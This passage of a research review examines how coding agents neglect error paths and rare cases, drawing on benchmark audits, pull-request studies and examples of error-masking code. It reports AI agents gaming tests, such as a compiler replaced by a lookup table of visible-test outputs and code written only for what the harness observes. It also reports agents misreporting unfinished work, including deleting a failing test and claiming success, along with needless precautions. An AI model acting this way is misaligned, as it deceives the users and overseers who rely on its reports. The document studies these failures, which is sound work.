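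Li and colleagues used these gaps to generate 1,014 new tests for 211 issues and ran them on patches from ten leading agents. Of the patches that had previously passed, 329 (about 8.5%) failed the new tests. The researchers inspected 66 of these and found at most one that might have been acceptable.

In another Django issue, django-11276, the new tests caught an incomplete fix by the agent Trae. The function `escape()` replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes. A second function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links, and has to convert the codes back first. The issue called for a new format for one code. The programmers updated both functions, but Trae updated only `escape()`. The original test checked the output of `escape()`, which was correct. The new test passed an address through both functions, and the resulting link was broken. Trae had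 made the change described in the issue, and the omission would appear only when an address contained the affected character.

Some gaps don't involve such knock-on effects. For django-14017, the original tests checked that a function accepted valid types but not that it rejected invalid ones. For an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, every test input gave the same result whether a program rounded a number or cut off its decimals.

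The audits of SWE-bench Verified compare as follows:

| Study | Passing patches | How wrong patches came to light | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 from 3 agents | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 from 3 agents | PatchDiff, then inspection of a sample | About 11%, estimated |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | New tests aimed at unrun lines and wrong fixes | 19.8%, or 15.2% without 53 issues |
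| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 from 10 agents | New tests aimed at altered fixes | 8.5% |

The shares differ mostly because the audits used different tests, and partly because they examined different agents. UTBoost, an older tool that also has a language model write extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or 1%. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost on their own sample, where it rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among the 329 that their own tests rejected. Together the two tools rejected 444 patches, about 11.5%. Since they caught mostly different patches, there are probably faulty ones that both missed. So the audits give minimum figures for faulty patches, apart from any correct patches they rejected by mistake.

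### What maintainers would accept

A person who reviews a patch can notice problems that no test covers. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

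METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for their inconsistency. Before this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for passing AI patches was only a third to a half.

Maintainers rejected patches for one of three main reasons: the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions). Only the first two count as broken or missing behaviour, so a rejection did not always mean that the code was wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude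 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change was fewer failed tests and more complaints about quality, and most of the improvement in Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in quality.

The rejected half therefore includes working code that a maintainer disliked. The accepted patches may still contain faults, because the maintainers had to judge them by reading and could not run the project's automated checks. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

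### Tests that reject correct code

Benchmark tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 issues that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each issue, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the issues reviewed, the tests required details that a correct solution need not share. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not specify.

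These percentages cover issues chosen because a strong model often failed them, and flawed tests are one reason for such failures, so they don't apply to the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one. That sample is small and not random, but it suggests false negatives are much rarer outside the hard cases.

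The audits may also reject correct patches, because new tests derived from the programmers' fix may treat an arbitrary choice as a requirement. This happened on 53 issues in *SWE-ABS*, and it is also why Wang, Pradel and Liu left 51 patches undecided. Li and colleagues guard against it by rewriting the programmers' fix in equivalent ways, such as renaming variables, and discarding any test that fails on a rewritten version. They then use a language model to screen out other tests tied to one implementation. The two steps removed 23% of their candidate tests. But such checks cannot determine what an issue's author wanted when the author did not specify it, which is most common for unusual inputs.

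OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Reviewers also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. A review led by AI agents named this as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers named it in 9.4%. Yu and colleagues found weak tests to be far more common. On 150 tasks from the same benchmark, their stronger test suites lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI asked whether a task was too flawed to use and what its main flaw was, while Yu and colleagues counted any task where a patch that had passed the original tests failed a new one.

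OpenAI's first review found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the issues and solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the programmers' fix for one Django issue, including an early exit for a missing username or password. A patch may therefore handle a rare case because the model is reproducing a solution from its training data. If this is common, agents leave out more on new projects than the audits of SWE-bench suggest.

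### Visible tests and hidden tests

An experimenter who sets new tasks can write hidden tests from the specification in advance. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification, some starter code and visible tests that it can run as often as its budget allows. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check them in combination. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately that a query can join tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, so the hidden tests add no requirements.

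The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

One of the databases passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, although even the strongest had some. (The paper measured strength with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is a rough guide to programming ability.) Gaps also grew with program size. The paper's summary gives an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code, but the underlying result is about 27 points and describes the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rather than the average. The relationship is also loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

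Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap", and one of their cases fits the name. An agent that had to write a C compiler instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up each test in the table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program that managed the run kept the version with the higher visible score. The model's weights did not change during the run, so selection by visible test results was enough to replace the real compiler with the lookup table.

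Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together, as in the database with the 65-point gap. This can happen without any attempt to game the tests. Suppose a program passes every visible test, but each feature still fails in 10% of the situations that those tests omit, independently of the others. A hidden test that puts three features into new situations will pass with probability

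$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

This imperfect program was not written to game the tests, yet it has a gap of 27 points. With five features per test, the gap would be 41 points. A large gap shows that visible scores overstate what the program can do, but not that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A small gap doesn't prove quality either, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The gap also doesn't measure the neglect of rare cases very well, because most of the hidden tests detect incomplete work on common tasks, such as joining tables and grouping rows in one database query. Leaving common tasks incomplete is arguably worse than omitting a check for an input that hardly anyone will enter.

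Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points. Still, if missing tests were the only cause, the gap should have shrunk on every task, so the mixed results suggest that some gaps come from a lack of feedback and others from the difficulty of the work.

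### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

An appendix to *SpecBench* covers its most relevant case for error paths, Claude's C Compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line program under human supervision. The compiler was developed using a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, and it compiles all of them correctly. Every program in that suite is valid, so the suite never tests whether a compiler rejects invalid programs.

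Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on their own tests for the C compiler task, which had not been used to develop the compiler. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs. The published totals imply that the compiler failed at least 43 of them. It accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a `break` statement outside any loop, and the assignment of text to a number. On valid programs that combined several features, it passed more than 97% of the tests.

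The missing-signal explanation predicts this pattern. The compiler was reliable on the kind of input its test suite covered, including combinations of features, and unreliable on invalid programs, which the suite left out entirely. Rejecting invalid programs is a large part of a compiler's job, and checks such as the one for a stray `break` are simple to write, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation. But this is one program, and there is no version that the same model wrote without the suite, so the model might have left out the same checks anyway.

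### Stated requirements that the examples leave out

*SpecBench* tested models from early 2026 and before. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as coding agents that had to build or improve other AI agents, each meant for one recurring job. In 10 of the 25 tasks, the coding agent built a complete agent from a written requirement. In another 10, it added features to an existing agent, and in the remaining 5 it tried to raise an agent's benchmark score.

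For each of the first 20 tasks, the coding agent received the full requirement and two example cases to try its work on. Six hidden cases then tested the result. Some of them covered points the requirement stated but the examples did not show, which makes them closer to rare cases than most of SpecBench's hidden tests. A language model graded each result against criteria drawn from the requirement.

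Runs that created a new agent and had a final score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The best average for any model and tool was 19.1 on creating agents and 31.6 on adding features. Some of the programs looked complete but did no real work when run. In other runs, the coding agent reported finishing work that its own records showed it had not done.

Two examples can show only a small part of a requirement, so a high score on them was not strong evidence of success, though the coding agents had the rest of the requirement in writing. Some of the shortfall may come from the language model inside the delivered agents, which could fail even in a well-built program. Every entry in a group of tasks used the same model. More examples, an instruction to test and a longer time limit per case all changed the scores, but hidden scores stayed low in every variation.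 As in *SpecBench*, more feedback did not close the gap.

### The same agent with and without test results

Hidden-test scores alone cannot reveal the shift of effort that the incentive explanation predicts, because they do not show what the agent would have done without visible tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents with and without visible tests, though on only one task. Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts and warned against writing a single demonstration page. A suite of 222 tests checked how the table behaved on a page that used the parts.

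In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They wrote real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the suite and see which tests passed, but they couldn't read the test code. In 11 of these, the agents ran the suite and scored 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never ran it and scored 161.

Ma and colleagues then examined whether the demonstration page used the library. In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, at least one major function, such as sorting or selecting rows, existed only in the page or was in the library but never used. In one run there was no library. To confirm this, they disabled library functions and reran the tests. Where the page had its own copy of a function, the score did not change. In a run where the page did use the library, disabling the code for resizing columns broke 12 of 29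 tests.

Access to the tests also reduced other work that the tests didn't measure. Without access, the Claude agent wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run and packaged the library for others to install. With access, it did neither in any of six runs, even when the library was sound. In one run, the GPT-5.5 agent stated its plan as "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the program that runs the tests).

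This is close to the comparison that Wang and Huang propose for estimating $\lambda$, the influence of evaluation on an agent's behaviour. Access to test results greatly improved what the tests measured and reduced several things they didn't measure. This result fits the incentive model better than any of the audits do. But the sample is small, with three runs for each combination of agent and instructions, and the agents neglected the structure of the code rather than its handling of rare inputs. Access to the tests made the agents handle more of the required behaviour because this suite was unusually thorough.

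The study also examines only how finished models respond to tests while they work. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the tendency comes from the later stages of training. The nearest evidence on that point is a benchmark by Thaman, cited by Zhao and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning after initial training raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tests from 0.6% to 13.9%. This is only indirect evidence about thoroughness, because exploiting a test is a different fault from neglecting a rare case.

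## Error handling in the code agents submit

In everyday work, a coding agent usually submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that people can review, revise and merge into a project. Many projects keep their pull requests public on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so researchers can check which parts of these changes the tests cover, without setting the agents any tasks.

### Which new lines the tests run

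*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,882 pull requests, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python, from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' contributions to GitHub projects. They came from Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed its tests.

The researchers then ran the projects' test suites to see which of the agents' new lines the tests executed. They could do this only for merged pull requests in projects that they managed to build, which left 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. A new line counts as covered if at least one test runs it and as missed if none does. Each line also gets a label for its type of statement, such as an assignment or a function call. The miss rate for a type is

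$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{missed lines}}{\text{covered lines} + \text{missed lines}}$$

Two of the types deal with errors. A throw statement signals an error, and a try-catch statement runs its second part only if its first part raises one. The agents added 43 Java lines labelled try-catch, and the tests missed 37 of them (86.0%).

| Type of line | Java: lines added | Java: miss rate | Python: lines added | Python: miss rate |
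|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Throw | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% |
| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| If | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |

The contrast is stark in Java, but it comes from very few lines in at most ten projects, so a handful of pull requests could account for it. The Python data covers far more lines, but the contrast is much weaker because the tests missed most lines of every type. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines, including any error handling. Python's `continue` statements, which skip to the next round of a loop, had a higher miss rate (90.2%) than either kind of error handling.

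The labels also make the try-catch figure harder to interpret. Each line takes the label of the innermost statement containing it, so an assignment inside a catch block should count as an assignment. So the 86.0% probably describes mainly the lines that open try-catch blocks, although the paper presents it as the rate for the lines inside them.

The agents' own tests helped less than one would expect from their number. In pull requests that included test changes, the changes raised average coverage of the new lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones showed any gain. In many of the Java pull requests without a gain, existing tests already ran every new line. Of the Python pull requests without a gain, this was true of only 8%, while 74.8% added tests that still didn't run the agent's untested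 lines.

### Whether people test more

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their figures cannot show that agents test less than people do. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) provide part of that comparison in *Testing with Coding Agents*. They studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Each project had some pull requests with detectable agent involvement and some without.

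Overall, pull requests with agent involvement changed tests about as often as those without, 60.1% compared with 59.4%. But agents did more of their work in projects where people rarely change tests. For pull requests of the same size within a typical project, the researchers estimated that 55.0% of those with agent involvement changed tests, compared with 45.8% of the others. In the 95 projects they could build, they detected no difference in how much of the changed code the tests ran. Of the tests that agents added, 6.4% had no oracle, meaning they didn't check a result, compared with 10.6% of those added in the human group.

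So the 49.6% is weak evidence of neglect, because it may mostly reflect the projects where agents work. The comparison is also limited, since people took part in the agent-supported pull requests and some of the "human" ones may contain undetected agent code. It also has no separate figures for error handling.

The closest human baseline for testing error handling is an older study, *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021), which measured test coverage in 27 well-established Java libraries, most of them more than a decade old. Tests ran a significantly smaller share of the code in catch blocks, and of throw statements, than of the surrounding code. Code in try blocks had about the same coverage as the rest, as one would expect, since it runs when nothing goes wrong. In the bottom quarter of the libraries, tests ran at most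 17% of the code in catch blocks.

The same researchers planted 12,331 small faults in the libraries' error handling. The human-written test suites caught 68% of them, even though they cover error paths less than other code. The agents' Java code shows the same weakness, but nobody has yet measured whether it is worse there than in human pull requests to the same projects.

### Untested, absent or wrong

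Like coverage, a miss rate measures only lines that exist. An agent could therefore reduce its miss rate to zero by deleting every error handler that the tests don't reach, which would make its programs worse.

An untested handler may still be correct, and a reviewer may have read it carefully. A test can also run a faulty handler without checking what it does. The high miss rates show only that many handlers were never run by a test. This still matters because Yuan and colleagues traced many catastrophic failures to handlers whose faults a simple test would have exposed.

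Later repairs are more direct evidence of faults. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that corrected an earlier one within 30 days. They used a language model to classify whether each candidate fixed something the earlier change had introduced, and its labels matched those of human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

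The difference is real, but the rate is small and covers faults of every kind. Some of the difference may come from how people use agents. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, and a developer who merges quickly and sends the agent back for corrections will produce more fixes. The 30-day limit also captures common faults better than rare ones, because a mistake in handling disk failures may go unnoticed until a disk fails.

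The coverage and repair figures describe only accepted work, which excludes much of what agents produce. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh's *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46.41% of the fixes that four agents proposed. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers found that none of the agent pull requests they examined was ready to merge, although 38% of the agent's attempts had passed the maintainers' tests.

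### Checks that the human version had

Finding missing code requires something to compare the program with. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) used human-written solutions to 230 Java tasks from real projects. Four small open models each wrote one answer per task. Two were versions of DeepSeekCoder, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and two were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion. On average, 43.1% of the answers that compiled were less robust than the human version, 42.9% were equally robust and 14.1% were more robust. The less robust share ranged from 33.9% for the larger Qwen model to 52.3% for the smaller DeepSeek model.

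These percentages depend on what "robust" means. The researchers extracted the smallest true-or-false conditions from each program, such as `x > 5`. Let $A$ be the set of conditions in the generated code and $B$ the set in the human code. Their relative robustness index adds the shared conditions to the extra ones in the generated code, divides by the number in the human code and subtracts 1. They gave extra conditions the same weight as shared ones, so the formula simplifies:

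$$\text{RRI} = \frac{|A \cap B| + |A \setminus B|}{|B|} - 1 = \frac{|A|}{|B|} - 1$$

In effect, the index compares the number of conditions in two programs. The complete `split` has one condition, `k < 1`, and the incomplete version has none, so the incomplete version gets an index of −1, which correctly marks it as less robust. But adding a pointless test of whether the total exceeds 5 would raise the index to 0, and the program would count as equally robust while still accepting a `k` of zero. A program can also have fewer conditions simply because it solves the problem more neatly.

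The researchers' manual reading is more informative than the index. They went through the 437 answers with an index below zero, including some that had not compiled, and set aside those too wrong to compare. In the remaining 400 they found nine kinds of problem. Four kinds of missing check made up about 90% of the cases:

- **Null checks**, the most common, confirm that a variable refers to an actual object before the program uses it.
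- **Specific-value checks** look for a particular value that needs separate treatment, such as an array length of zero.
- **Range checks** keep a number or a position in a list within its limits.
- **Boolean checks** consult a true-or-false setting, for example one that records the current state of the program.

The less common omissions were type checks, assertions (statements that stop a program if a condition is false) and error handling with try-catch. The other two kinds of error were conditions the model wrote incorrectly, either by referring to something undefined or by misplacing a boundary, such as writing `<` instead of `<=`.

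Most of the gap therefore came from checks on inputs and program state rather than try-catch statements, which appeared in only about 3% of the human solutions and 1–3% of the generated ones. About 70% of the problems involved code that belonged on the first line of the function, where programmers usually validate inputs.

The models were often close to writing the missing check. Where an `if` should have appeared, it was among the model's three most likely next words or symbols in 69% of cases. The models always took their top choice in this test. Random sampling would sometimes have produced the `if`, and training could then have reinforced it.

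Making `if` more likely in the smaller DeepSeek model's output lowered its share of less robust code from 56.5% to 35.7%. However, an index that counts conditions will improve whenever a model writes more of them. Test results were mixed, with the share of tasks solved rising from 45.7% to 47.8% for the larger DeepSeek model but falling from 39.1% to 37.0% for the smaller Qwen model.

The 43.1% figure is a poor guide to current agents. It comes from small 2024 models that wrote single functions without running any code, and more than half of their answers failed the tests. The larger model in each family did better, and current agents use far stronger models and can test their own work. The list of missing checks remains more relevant than the percentage, since null values and empty arrays are still easy to forget.

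### Fewer bugs, by another measure

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, August 2025) also compared generated code with human code, but reached what looks like the opposite result, that the generated code had fewer bugs. The researchers had GPT-4o solve Python programming puzzles, then ran its solutions and human ones through SonarQube, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it.

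The tool can detect a bad line, but without a specification it can't detect a missing one, so it could pass the incomplete `split` without a warning. Programming puzzles also tend to guarantee valid input, which removes much of the need for checks. When the researchers ran 15 solutions from each group, all the human ones passed, compared with 53% of those GPT-4o wrote from the question alone. Showing the model human solutions to the same question raised its pass rate to 87%. Fine-tuning it on other examples gave a pass rate of 47%, even though the fine-tuned model's code had the fewest serious warnings.

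The size of the human disadvantage is also doubtful. The paper's "bug rates" of 71% to 88% for the most serious bugs in human code are shares of all the bugs found, because the percentages for the human code and the three sets of generated code add up to 100 at each level of difficulty. The human collection contains several solutions to each question, so its share may be larger partly because it has more code.

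The result is compatible with the missing checks that Li, He and colleagues found, because generated code can have fewer suspicious lines than human code and still leave out more of what the task requires.

### How agents describe unfinished work

An omission does more harm when the agent reports that the work is complete, because the user then has less reason to look for it. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research described this from experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large, loosely specified tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then declared the task finished. It tended to skip the harder parts and those whose completion was hard to check. Opus 4.6 did this less, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its ability to work with more text at once.

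In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one operation can wait while others continue, and to let users interrupt it at certain points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, but when asked directly whether it had converted the program, the model answered that it had not.

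In another case, a setup script printed errors showing that it had failed, and the agent reported the task as done without mentioning them. Greenblatt also found that the models tended to avoid testing a program end to end and to use narrow tests that were very likely to pass.

These are one person's observations, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the conditions were unusual. Many of the tasks were very hard or difficult to check, and agents often worked on them for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects far fewer such problems when a developer works closely with an agent on typical software tasks.

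*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a broader sample of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its work, typically by claiming success too early. Faulty code appeared in 17.82%, and the two problems occurred in the same session more often than chance would predict.

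The 22.58% is a share of objections, equal to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one, and fewer if some sessions had several. Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but total objections per message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

Developers can object only to what they notice, so if an agent leaves out an error path and nobody triggers it during the session, the log contains no complaint about it. Some developers also objected to thoroughness, such as when they had asked for minimal code and the agent added checks for unusual cases in data the program had already validated.

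In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, measured overselling without relying on complaints. A language model compared agents' claims with the commands and results recorded in about 8,600 sessions. An agent that says tests pass, for example, is overselling if it never ran them. Cases were severe if they had serious consequences or involved blatant misconduct, such as reading a failed test and reporting success. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.1% of those from Transluce's own staff.

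In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted one it could not get to work, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user the tests were converted. The remaining tests could then all pass, but they covered one case fewer.

The 1.8% excludes milder overstatement. It also isn't a rate of incomplete work, because Zhang chose not to measure laziness, which took reading the whole session to detect and was hard to prove even then. SWE-chat supplied more than a quarter of the sessions Tang and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

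### Reward training as a suspected cause

Greenblatt suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-grade tasks may have rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they skipped them. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that rewards favour working code and signs of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. Both present their explanations as guesses.

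The agent admitted the gap in the asynchronous conversion as soon as someone asked, so an inability to see it probably doesn't explain the original summary. But a model could have learned to write confident summaries from human examples as easily as from rewards. It could also have learned to leave error handling untested from human examples, since this was common in Java libraries long before these agents existed.

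Researchers cannot separate these causes using session logs and pull requests, because every agent in them had already finished training. Comparing different agents doesn't help much, since they differ in their training data, tools and instructions as well as their rewards. Even that comparison is often impossible. One of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used does not record which model wrote the code, and in the other, Claude models account for 94.9% of the responses with a known model. Zhang knew which models wrote the code but warns against comparing them, because people gave them different tasks. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare the programs those copies write.

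## Defensive code that hides failures

Many programmers complain of the opposite problem, that coding agents write too much defensive code. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote in October that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation fails, and it stops the program unless some part of the code catches it. Karpathy suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause and jokingly called for better rewards in cases of exceptions. In a second post, he made fun of how an agent would divide one number by another. One programmer replied that models replaced unexpected values with fake ones so that a function could never fail.

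Other programmers report try-catch blocks around code that has no reason to fail, checks for fields that always exist, and invented defaults for data that should never be missing. The habit isn't universal. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), three older, smaller models each wrote 150 scripts for construction safety. Only 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's scripts included any basic error handling, compared with 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

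### A failed query that returns zero

The most harmful version of this habit is easy to miss because the code looks careful. Here is a function that an online shop might use to read a price from its database:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        return db.fetch_price(item_id)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Could not read the price, using 0")
        return 0
```

If the database connection drops, the function returns 0 and the shop gives the item away. The function also returns 0 for an item that really is free, so the return value doesn't distinguish the two cases. If `fetch_price` contains a mistake, such as the wrong table name, every query fails and everything in the shop becomes free. The program logs a warning, but no code responds to it. Without the `try` block, the exception would have stopped the sale and shown which line failed.

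### Why training might favour a plausible default

Programmers who complain about this code often blame tests, because a crash fails a test while a plausible default may pass. Suppose a test checks only that the shop's checkout page loads, and the database is unreachable in the test environment. An attempt that lets the exception through fails, and one that returns 0 passes. If four of eight attempts return 0 and the other four crash, GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so training reinforces hiding the error.

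This can happen only if a test triggers the failure and still passes when the code returns the default. Both versions would fail a test that requires a price of 1,999 cents. If the database works in every test, both versions pass and earn the same reward. The explanation is therefore most plausible where test environments are incomplete or tests check little more than whether the code crashes. Fuzzing would have the same weakness if it rewarded a program merely for not crashing.

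The idea that training rewards cause this habit is still a hypothesis, which practitioners inferred from the code of finished models. Models could also have picked up the habit from human-written code, where Yuan and colleagues found handlers that ignored errors or only logged them. To check directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, using tests that trigger failures. One copy's tests would accept any result that avoids a crash, while the other's would require the program to report the error. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

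The closest study is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). They took four versions of a model without safety training, saved at different stages of OpenAI's o3 reinforcement learning run. They trained some copies on invented documents claiming that the grader preferred one coding style and that someone else, such as users, preferred the opposite. For other copies, they swapped the two preferences. One of the three style choices was whether code should catch exceptions and return a fallback or fail at once.

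Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with a given style when the grader supposedly prefers it, and $R_2$ the share when the grader supposedly prefers the opposite. The grader's influence is the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

If 80% of programs use fallbacks in the first case and 50% in the second, the gap is $\ln 4 - \ln 1 \approx 1.39$. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three styles and 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the earliest and latest versions of the model. The corresponding gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. The increase was less certain on a set of realistic programming exercises.

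This suggests that more reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what it believes the grader wants. A model that came to believe graders reward fallbacks would probably write more of them. But Højmark and colleagues gave the model its belief themselves, so their result does not show that ordinary tests would produce it. The average also includes two styles that have nothing to do with errors, which are the choice of quotation marks and how lists are built.

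### The amount of defensive code and its correctness

Agents can write too much defensive code and still leave out necessary checks, because adding more of it doesn't make it correct. For example, `split` could respond to a `k` of zero by returning an empty list instead of raising the required error. This would prevent a crash, but calling `split(1000, 0)` would make ten dollars disappear from the accounts. The robustness index that Li, He and colleagues used would not detect this, because it only counts conditions. A test with `k = 0` would expose the mistake, but Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests often miss the error handling in agents' pull requests.

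*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take precautions that the available evidence shows are unnecessary. It uses 200 pairs of tasks built from 50 open-source projects. The tasks in each pair differ in a single fact. For example, the rest of the program might guarantee that a function never receives a null value, which makes a null check unnecessary, while the paired task lacks that guarantee, so the check is reasonable.

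Eight models attempted both versions of every task three times. When the fact was present, the share of runs with an unnecessary precaution ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Of the runs with an unnecessary precaution, 92.7% still completed the task, so a pass-or-fail reward would rarely have discouraged the precaution. Twenty developers reviewed a sample of successful runs and would have accepted the work unchanged in 38% of cases with an unnecessary precaution and 78% of cases without one.

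These figures also include needless backups, repeated tests and requests for confirmation. Surplus guards and broad exception handlers fall mainly in one group of tasks, where the state of the project rules out the failure. In that group, the average rate was 39.2% without the fact that rules out the failure and 30.2% with it, so the agents adjusted only slightly. Some may not have noticed the fact, which was usually in the repository and not in their instructions.

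The *ParanoiaEval* judge determined whether a precaution was unnecessary by checking whether it would become reasonable if the decisive fact were absent. This test is useful for deciding whether to write a guard, but a necessary guard can still do the wrong thing when it triggers.

If the specification defines how to respond to a failure, the code should respond that way. If the specification doesn't cover the failure, a fallback masks the error when anyone using the result could mistake it for a real answer. The handler should also catch only the failure it is meant for, because one that catches everything will hide programming mistakes too.

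| Failure | Response | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The price query fails | Return 0 | Error masking, because 0 could be a real price |
| The price query fails | Show "price unavailable" and block the sale | Legitimate, because nobody could mistake this for a price |
| An optional settings file does not exist | Use the defaults in the specification | Legitimate, because the specification allows it |
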